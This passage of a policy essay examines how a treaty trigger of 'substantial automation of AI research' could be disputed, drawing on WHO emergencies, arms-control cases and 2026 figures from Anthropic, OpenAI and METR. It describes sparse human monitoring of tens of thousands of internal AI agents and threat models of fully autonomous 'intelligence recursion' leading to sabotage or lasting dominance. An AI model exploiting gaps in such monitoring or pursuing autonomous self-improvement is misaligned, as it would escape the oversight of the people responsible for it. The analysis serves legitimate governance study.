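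So the officials were good at recognising events that mattered, but they often flagged ones that did not. For a reporting duty, over-reporting is a better error than under-reporting, because an unnecessary notification takes the WHO some hours to read. The study recommended clearer definitions and more specific criteria. An obvious limit is that the outbreaks were imaginary, so the officials did not risk losing tourists or exports by reporting them, a risk that gives officials a reason to answer no in a real outbreak.

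### Declaring the emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization makes the final decision on whether to declare an emergency, after taking advice from a committee of experts and consulting the government concerned. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox even though the committee could not agree, with nine members against and six in favour.

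Most of the criticism has been about late declarations. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died in West Africa. Emails that the Associated Press published the next year showed that senior officials had worried in June that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies, though neither consideration is part of the definition.

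When Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee advised against a declaration three times. In June 2019, after the disease had reached Uganda, the committee accepted that the event was extraordinary and could spread across borders, but thought that formal recommendations would not improve the response. Under the definition in the Regulations, the event must also be one that may require a coordinated international response, and such a response was already under way. The committee seems to have considered instead whether a declaration would help, which is a sensible question but not part of the definition. Tedros declared the emergency on 17 July, after a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border. By then over 1,600 people had died.

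The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and divided over whether to recommend a declaration. Some members thought it was too early, given that the choice was all or nothing. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the definition a week earlier. It also found that too many governments did little throughout February, which suggests that the lost week mattered less than how governments responded to the declaration. Many reacted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the Regulations.

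The amendments that governments adopted in June 2024 gave that idea a legal form by adding a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. It must have spread widely in several states, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also exceed the capacity of their health systems and cause "substantial" social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of both. It must require faster and stronger international action. The Director-General also decides whether these conditions are met. The amendments entered into force in September 2025 for most parties, but the United States rejected them.

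After the Ebola outbreaks, reviewers had asked for an intermediate alert below the existing emergency level, so that the WHO could act before it was sure. Negotiators discussed a lower tier but dropped it. The new, higher tier may help to mobilise governments in the worst cases, but it doesn't help a committee that thinks the evidence falls just short of an emergency. It also adds another threshold to argue about when everyone involved will be busy.

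### Decider, default and loser

| Trigger | Decider | If nobody decides | Who objects to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious consequences" (Resolution 1441) | None named | Disputed: force is lawful, or it is not | Most UN members |
| "Significant non-performance" (Resolution 2231) | Any participant in the deal, then the Council if it can agree | After a notification, sanctions return | Iran, Russia and China |
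| A majority "appears likely" (Northern Ireland Act) | The Secretary of State, subject to the courts | No poll | Nationalists, who still address the minister |
| Two of four questions (Health Regulations) | The government concerned | The WHO can ask, using other sources | Rarely contested openly |
| "Extraordinary event" (Health Regulations) | The Director-General | No emergency | Critics of its timing, mostly |

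The adjectives explain little of the difference in outcomes. "Significant" is no clearer than "serious", but the snapback produced a definite result in 30 days, while Resolution 1441 led to a war that its opponents considered illegal. Resolution 1441 had no agreed default if the Council stayed silent, so France could treat silence as a refusal, the United States could treat it as permission, and neither had to give way.

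The default outcome also determines who has to persuade whom. Before September 2025, Iran needed only one friendly veto to block new UN sanctions, but under the snapback it needed nine votes and no veto to keep the old ones from returning. In Northern Ireland, those who want a poll have to persuade the minister, because an undecided minister can leave things as they are. An undecided Director-General of the WHO can do the same, which may partly explain why the organization's declarations have tended to be late.

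Whether the losing side accepts a decision depends partly on how much is at stake. Governments seldom deny that a health emergency exists once the Director-General has declared one, but the recommendations that follow are not binding. In January 2020 the WHO advised against restricting travel, and dozens of countries restricted it anyway. They could accept the declaration because it left them free to ignore the advice. Iran could not ignore the return of sanctions in the same way. The border poll is the only one of the four cases in which the stakes are high and the losing side has so far kept to the procedure. In that case courts have authority over the decider, and rival states usually have no such courts.

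In one respect, a trigger for AI research would be harder to enforce than the snapback, which let the Europeans restore sanctions on their own territory without Iran's permission. If a treaty required inspections by default once one government notified the other that it believed a laboratory had substantially automated its research, the inspectors would still need the other government to let them in.

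## What "substantial automation of AI research" could mean in 2026

To demand such inspections, a government would first have to argue that a laboratory on the other side had met the condition. In 2026, AI companies disclosed enough about their own research to show how that argument might go. Most of the figures come from two American companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT).

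### Four open parts

Epoch AI, a research institute, divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing, and communicating. OpenAI used this taxonomy to classify the work its researchers hand to agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer). According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents did more work of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Automation at OpenAI was therefore well advanced if research means all six phases, but had barely started if it means only deciding which ideas are worth pursuing.

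"Automated" is just as ambiguous when people supervise the work. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Whether that code counts as automated depends on whether the word refers to writing the code or being responsible for it.

Epoch AI also has a scale for this, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A treaty that says only "automation" could mean any of the top three levels.

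Human supervision can also be sparse. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further safety checks and passed about 50 of those to a person. Researchers also look at the results they asked for, but no human could have followed most of the agents' work step by step.

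People need to agree on a unit of measurement before they can debate how much automation is "substantial". By mid-August, OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 76 per cent of the total. Until June, their total running time had been below that of the human staff, so a trigger set at half of all working hours would have taken effect during the summer. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also counts the hours agents spend on failed approaches in full.

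Counting tasks avoids that problem, but the result depends on how the laboratory divides its work. Suppose a laboratory lists ten tasks and AI leads two of them, or 20 per cent. If the laboratory splits one of those two into six smaller tasks, AI now leads seven of fifteen, or 47 per cent, although nobody has changed how they work.

The phrase also leaves unclear whose research to measure. A country might have 10,000 AI researchers, with 1,000 in a laboratory that has automated 60 per cent of its work and the rest in laboratories that have automated 10 per cent. The national figure would be only 15 per cent, even though the leading laboratory may be the one a rival country fears. If the treaty instead covered any single laboratory, a ten-person start-up that let agents do nearly everything would trigger inspections of little use. Drafters could close this gap, one of the easier ones, by naming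 a minimum size.

### Similar wording in proposals, letters and laws

No treaty proposal or bill appears to use the exact phrase "substantial automation of AI research". Proposals for AI treaties have mostly relied on thresholds of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check that nobody is training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart use this amount as a proxy for risk because they think AI safety is too poorly understood to support a more direct test.

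The advantage is that inspectors can count chips. But a laboratory could automate much of its research without starting a larger training run, by giving more of its existing chips to agents. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international rules may later have to cover how models are run as well as their initial training.

Legislators have also preferred numerical thresholds. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, uses two, neither of which depends on whether people or AI systems do the research. The law applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

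The closest wording in an open letter comes from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This makes human involvement the test, whatever share of the work AI does. A laboratory where agents did 95 per cent of the research could comply as long as people approved the projects and gave some help. The signatories came from both of the countries that matter most for a treaty, so this version might be easier to agree on. It would also take effect much later than "substantial automation" would on most readings.

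The companies themselves usually speak of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic also called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause. Neither company proposed a share of automation that should trigger a duty.

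### Code, and what it says about research

Under the loosest plausible reading, research is substantially automated once AI writes most of a laboratory's code. Anthropic had passed that point by May 2026, when Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Anthropic's engineers also shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

The objection is that a laboratory can produce code faster without learning anything faster. As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the constraint. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by the time the other steps take. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, with everything else unchanged, a project would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of its former time, so the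 researcher would work about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took 70 per cent of the time, the researcher would work about 2.6 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, applied more elaborate economic models to the same question. Assuming that each line of code was as useful as before, he estimated under every model he tried that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done. Some of his colleagues disagree. The main weakness is the assumption about usefulness, because code that takes almost no effort to write may be longer or less necessary than code an engineer had to type.

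Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* gave a much lower outside estimate of the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI, about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the spring. According to gentic.news, the median answer in a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was a fourfold increase in output. The estimates measure slightly different things, but a negotiator could cite either as the effect of AI on research that spring.

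### Research that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced on 17 September 2026, comes closest to directly measuring "substantial automation of AI research". *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 items, 378 of them in the most detailed category. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

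Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5. Governments could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, depending on whether they took "substantial" to mean a quarter of the work or half. If the treaty counted collaboration as automation, Anthropic would have crossed it under either reading.

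One weakness of the index for use in a treaty is that Claude, Anthropic's own product, rated its own contribution. Its ratings might be too generous or too strict, and outsiders have no records to check them against. The measure also changes quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027. If delegations spent a year negotiating whether "substantial" meant a quarter or a half, Anthropic might pass both thresholds before they signed.

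### The pace of progress

"Substantial" can also describe the effect of automation. If the treaty is meant to give governments time to respond, automation is substantial when it makes AI improve much faster. Anthropic's own policy uses this reading. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the company's threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

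In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and so had not reached the threshold. The company invited METR to examine the question. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff.

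In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had risen on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it used Anthropic's private numbers.

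Anthropic's statement in August and METR's result in November are therefore compatible, since 1.97 is less than 2. The difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. Even with a numerical trigger such as "a doubling of the pace of progress", the parties to a treaty could argue indefinitely on this evidence about whether a laboratory had met it, unless they agreed on how sure to be. If a best estimate above 2 is enough, Anthropic was just short in October. If the whole confidence interval has to be above 2, it was a long way short, and if any part of the interval will do, it had crossed the threshold.

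The cause matters as well as the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI by itself raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. So even a laboratory that had doubled its speed might not have done so through automation alone.

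The philosopher Toby Ord objects to the estimate itself. Claude Mythos, one of the models on the index, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and he thinks such runs bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the test scores.

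METR also listed reasons why it might be wrong. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR was concerned the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified" tasks that a program can grade, rather than extend to "messy" ones. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose a laboratory now gains 20 points a year on some index. That is twice the pace of a slow period of 10 points a year, but only about 1.5 times a longer average of 13. A trigger based on pace therefore has to specify the comparison period.

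### Research without people

The strictest reading would require AI to do the research without people. Anthropic found no such work in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5 a system would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it by itself.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

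That last figure can support either side because it counts all interventions equally. An intervention might be one sentence of advice or the idea that made the experiment succeed.

A test by outsiders might not settle the matter either. Suppose an independent group gave agents unpublished research questions, and the agents did all the engineering without help, but the scientists who posed the questions rejected the agents' conclusions. One government could call that automated research, while the other could say only the engineering was automated.

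### Crossed and not crossed

| Reading of "substantial automation" | Latest value | Source | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | More than 80 per cent of merged code, May 2026 | Anthropic | Yes |
| AI leads most of the research | 26 per cent of research and development work, August 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater | No, though it would be at a quarter |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | About 2 times, October 2026, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 | METR, from Anthropic's data | Too close to call |
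| AI does research without people | None of the work measured, August 2026 | Anthropic | No |

These figures all come from the same company within six months. Suppose that China and the United States had signed the imagined treaty in 2025 and Beijing invoked the trigger in November 2026. Both governments could defend their positions using only accurate statements. Beijing could say that Claude writes four fifths of Anthropic's code, takes a large part in nine tenths of its research, and has helped double the pace of that research. Washington could reply that Claude does none of the research on its own, that people direct three quarters of it closely or do it themselves, and that the doubling rests on tests a computer can grade.

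Beijing would probably have the stronger argument on ordinary meaning. Most people would call a laboratory substantially automated if machines write most of its code, run many of its experiments and measurably shorten its schedule. But Washington's reply is defensible enough for a government to keep using, particularly if the treaty gives no one the authority to settle the question.

Both governments would also have limited evidence to work with. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public information about the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's review was the main exception, but its independence was limited because Anthropic could redact whatever it liked, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR regretted that the public has to rely on its judgement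 more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

His second reason is serious, and it would apply more strongly to a treaty, because the state that asks for proof of automation is the one most likely to use that proof to catch up.

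Comparable figures from China are scarcer. In March 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax said that its M2.7 model could do 30 to 50 per cent of the workflow in the company's research on reinforcement learning, a branch of AI training in which models learn from rewards. That is higher than Anthropic's 26 per cent, but it covers only one kind of research and does not show who led the work. No Chinese laboratory appears to publish a regular index like Anthropic's, and no outside group has reported from inside one as METR did. An agreement that relied on published figures would therefore apply first to the companies that publish most, and would give them a reason to stop publishing.

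### How companies judge their own thresholds

Several AI companies wrote thresholds of this kind for themselves before any government took up the idea. Each company writes, interprets and applies its own, so no rival disputes what the thresholds mean. That makes them a useful test of how much trouble vague wording causes by itself.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to the capabilities of the company's models. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to define the fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth that it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.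 The company also said that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level, so the disagreement was partly about what counts as a definition.

The October 2024 revision introduced a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It quantified "dramatic acceleration" as two years of such growth in one, which is 35 × 35 = 1,225, rounded to a thousandfold increase. Both conditions remained in the next revision, in March 2025, when NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that meeting either would bring new security protections.

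The junior-researcher criterion turned out to be hard to test, though it sounds more concrete than the acceleration criterion. As models approached the highest scores on Anthropic's research tests, passing those tests no longer showed whether a model could do the job. In November 2025, Anthropic instead surveyed 18 of its staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, and the mean was more than a threefold increase, but none thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

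Three months later, 16 employees answered similar questions about Claude Opus 4.6. Eleven thought it unlikely or impossible that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with the other five. Each either became more pessimistic on reflection or had been thinking of an easier or different threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

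The company may well have been right, since some of the five had also said that the model could not handle a week's work. Even so, nearly a third of the respondents first gave an answer that the company had to reinterpret, although they used the model every day, worked for the company that wrote the threshold and had no rival's interests to defend. The follow-up was also one-sided if the company questioned only the five who thought the threshold was near, because it would have missed any doubtful "no".

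Staff estimates are also weak evidence because people can misjudge how much AI tools speed them up. In a controlled trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models have improved greatly since then, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed.

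METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) says the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating anything. A fuller version, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see.

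Later surveys gave larger numbers but were no more reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR, whose own estimate of 2 was for the same laboratory and month, treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company.

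By then Anthropic was judging itself mainly by the pace of progress. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's work was no longer decisive. The standard of two years of progress in one still dated from 2024, but the evidence had changed. The original threshold compared growth in effective compute with growth from 2018 to 2024. The figures that circulated in late 2026 came from test scores, and METR compared them with a period that began in March 2024, so a model could meet one version of the standard and not the other.

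Anthropic's estimates rose through the autumn. In August it put the speed-up below 2. According to thezvi, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave at least 1.5, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed".

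Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, translates a passage from a filing in early November, in which the company said it might soon meet its policy's definition, based on internal assessments and expectations for future models. It admitted that it had in the past failed to notice significant accelerations until after they had happened. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing the company said it had now crossed its threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

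The laboratory was probably more candid because it was writing for investors. A company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, so its lawyers have a reason to admit in a share prospectus that a threshold is near. Under a treaty where the same admission would bring foreign inspectors, they would have a reason not to make it. Governments should be careful about assuming that a laboratory as candid as this one was in November 2026 would be as candid under a treaty.

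Anthropic was less definite about what would follow from its admission. It had planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development by the time it reached the threshold, but in the filing it said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on how the company measured up to its policy and what new safety measures it would take.

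OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set their own thresholds at quite different points.

| Company and date of text | Threshold for faster AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Two years of average progress in one, compared with 2018 to 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Significantly" faster research, for example three times the pace of algorithmic progress |
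| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating", for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

A laboratory that had doubled its pace would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which amounts to a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI also sets a lower threshold, which a model reaches if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI could announce its automated intern without conceding that it had reached even this lower threshold. Job titles are vague in much the same way as "substantial", although they sound more precise.

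Google DeepMind's wording is closer than any other company's to the phrase in the imagined treaty. Successive versions went from a threefold speed-up to a twofold one and then to no number. Removing the number gives the company more room for judgement, since it could declare the threshold met at a 1.5-fold speed-up or wait for a threefold one. In November 2025 it reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached its thresholds for AI research. Checking that report against the text would require asking the company what it meant by "substantially".

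## Whether vague obligations are kept, and how a vague trigger fails

The AI companies had trouble applying their own vague thresholds even though no rival was contesting them. Governments do have rivals, and there is limited evidence on whether they keep vague promises. Negotiators tend to use their vaguest wording for the provisions that governments find hardest to accept, so when a government ignores such a provision, it is difficult to tell whether it did so because the wording was vague or because the duty was unwelcome.

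### Firm and flexible wording in the Paris Principles

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies a text that largely avoids this problem. The Paris Principles of 1991 describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution, an independent body that investigates abuses and advises on laws. Fifty people, few of whom represented governments, met in Paris for three days. Four participants drafted the text privately, and the meeting adopted it without debate on the last day. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993, so governments had almost no opportunity to weaken the parts they disliked.

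Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards such an institution might have and recorded which ones each of 107 countries had adopted. The Principles recommend eight of the safeguards firmly, mostly with the word "shall", and nine flexibly, mostly with "may". They do not mention the other five. Experts rated the firm and flexible recommendations about equally difficult to carry out, at about 2.5 out of 5.

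Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated chance of having a given safeguard was 74 per cent if the Principles recommended it firmly and 55 per cent if they left it out. Recommending it flexibly made no measurable difference compared with leaving it out. The comparison with older institutions is more worrying, though it is less reliable.

| Estimated chance that an institution has a safeguard | Founded before Paris | Founded after Paris |
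|---|---|---|
| Democracies, firm wording | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies, flexible wording | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states, firm wording | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian states, flexible wording | 64% | 44% |

A likely explanation is that an authoritarian government wants credit for having a human rights institution without suffering much from its work. Outsiders can easily check the firm items, so the government includes those and does less about the rest. Similarly, in Chile, a democracy that had recently been a dictatorship, a minister defended an institution that could not hear individual complaints by pointing out that the Principles did not require this power.

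The fall from 64 to 44 per cent is a comparison between different countries, only 30 of them authoritarian, so other differences between them could explain part of it. Experts also rated the firm safeguards as slightly more important, which may partly explain those safeguards' popularity. The study measured what governments wrote into law, which is weak evidence of how the institutions behaved.

The main difficulty for a treaty trigger is that "flexible" covers optional, conditional and vague wording. A government that ignores a provision saying it "may" do something has not breached an obligation. But if a treaty says a party "shall admit inspectors" once automation is substantial, a party that refuses might well be in breach. Its rival could then retaliate, which is rarely possible over human rights. An obligation with a vague AI trigger might therefore be kept more often than the flexible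 items in the Paris Principles.

The substitution would still be a risk. If an AI treaty combined a firm duty to file annual reports with a vague duty to admit inspectors, states would probably file their reports on time but admit few inspectors. Linos and Pegram gave a similar warning on Good Authority, a political science website, about the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which is firmer on cutting emissions than on adapting to a warmer climate.

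Linos and Pegram also found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China would have created institutions sooner if the firm provisions had been looser.

### Open patent terms, filled in at home

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in force since 1995, obliges members to protect patents. It also lets them take "appropriate measures" against abuse of patent rights and make exceptions that do not "unreasonably conflict" with a patent's normal use. The agreement defines neither phrase.

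In the early 2000s, a year of HIV treatment could cost more than $10,000. Governments in poorer countries wanted the power to let other firms make the drugs without the patent owner's permission (compulsory licensing). Argentina's law treated anti-competitive practices as abuse, and Brazil's also counted an owner's failure to exploit the patent. The United States complained about both laws in 2000 but settled with Brazil after about a year and Argentina after about two, before any panel had ruled on the wording.

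Statistical work on patent laws from 2000 to 2012 suggests this was part of a pattern. Democracies where fewer patients could get HIV drugs tended to be quicker to pass laws allowing licences in the public interest. Countries with fewer patented HIV medicines in active use on their markets were quicker to allow licences for patents the owner was not using. Governments gave the open terms the meaning their voters and industries needed. Both rich and poor countries had reason to avoid a ruling that might fix a meaning they disliked.

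Calling this a failure would be too harsh. In 2001 the organisation's members declared that governments could read the agreement in a way that supported public health, and a stricter text might have pushed some governments into openly breaking it. But a government could use the same method to protect a laboratory, by passing a regulation that defines "substantial automation" to exclude what its own companies have done.

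Most of this need not involve cheating. In 1993 the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom set out to break treaties, and that much apparent non-compliance came from unclear texts, governments' lack of capacity to carry out their promises, or the time that large social changes take. By their account, nearly all the arms control violations that the United States accused the Soviet Union of were open to argument. Other scholars reply that states keep their promises mainly because they promise little beyond what they would have done anyway. If so, their record of keeping those promises is poor evidence of how well they would comply with a treaty that sent foreign inspectors into their most valuable laboratories.

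### Each party adopts the reading that spares it

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how a conscientious government can still arrive at a reading that suits it. The treaty banned testing space-based "components" of a missile defence. When the Reagan administration wanted to develop such a defence in the 1980s, Congress insisted that its tests comply with this traditional interpretation. A special legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each proposed test under detailed internal rules. It approved devices that it thought could not work as components, often because they had too little power.

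The lawyers apparently applied their rules carefully. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the limits on a device were not always visible from outside. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

An AI ministry could write equally careful rules. It might count research as human if a person approves each project, leave out failed experiments, or use a national average. Each rule is defensible. But if both governments adopt rules like these, both can certify every year that the trigger has not been met, and no inspections ever take place. This failure is easy to miss because the treaty stays in force and nobody alleges a violation.

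If a government adopts a lenient reading, its rival can later claim the same one. That prospect should restrain two states whose laboratories are at a similar stage. It restrains a state with a long lead much less, because the leader benefits from leniency well before its rival can.

### Steps too small to count

The political scientist Dan Altman studied how states get around red lines, the limits that a rival has threatened to defend. His doctoral research covered territorial crises since 1918, with detailed studies of the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban Missile Crisis. He found that states often look for gaps in a red line and take as much as they can without clearly crossing it. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western sectors but did not attack the Western troops there. The Western powers flew in supplies and did not try to force their way through by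 road, so each side left the other to decide whether to fire first.

An imprecise line makes this easier. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of a party's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which is arguably still the periphery of a very large country, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to put its next radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States discovered the site in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

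Automation could advance the same way without anyone planning it. Suppose AI leads 10 per cent of a laboratory's research and the share grows by two percentage points a month. After a year it is 34 per cent, and after two years 58 per cent. A government that objects at 34 per cent has to explain why it said nothing at 32, and no single month's increase seems worth a diplomatic crisis. Its silence might also be used against it later, as practice that helped establish what both parties accepted. A contributor to the online discussion *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* thinks clear red lines for AI are hard to draw partly because progress comes from many small improvements.

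### Acting on a false alarm

A party can also apply the trigger too eagerly. In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying two ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port. They did not find the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologise.

False alarms of this sort can be common even when the warning signs are fairly reliable. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a rival's laboratory has automated enough to be dangerous, and that the signs an intelligence agency looks for, such as a sudden run of new models, appear in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones. In 100 such situations the signs would appear 26 times, 8 in dangerous cases and 18 in harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the alarms would be false.

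The Yinhe dispute ended within about six weeks because the accusation was exact, and an inspection could settle whether the two chemicals were in the containers. Under a vague trigger, if inspectors found that AI led 26 per cent of a laboratory's research, the accuser could call the alarm justified and the host could call it false. This makes it harder for a government to back down after a mistake, because it never has to accept that it was wrong.

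The same government may also combine this failure with the lenient reading, judging its rival's laboratories strictly and its own generously. It sees how much humans supervise the work in its own laboratories, but may know its rival's laboratories mainly by their results.

### "Intelligence recursion" as a red line

False alarms matter most when the response is an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that rival states would sabotage any country that tried to dominate AI, perhaps starting with cyberattacks on a training run and, at the extreme, going as far as bombing data centres. They were especially concerned about "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. If AI systems could do all the research and run in thousands of copies,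 a decade of progress might take a year, and the state that started first might never lose its lead.

A red line at fully autonomous research is clearer than one at "substantial automation", because "fully" leaves almost no borderline cases. But like the red line that scientists proposed in Beijing, it would not apply to a laboratory that kept a few people to approve the agents' plans.

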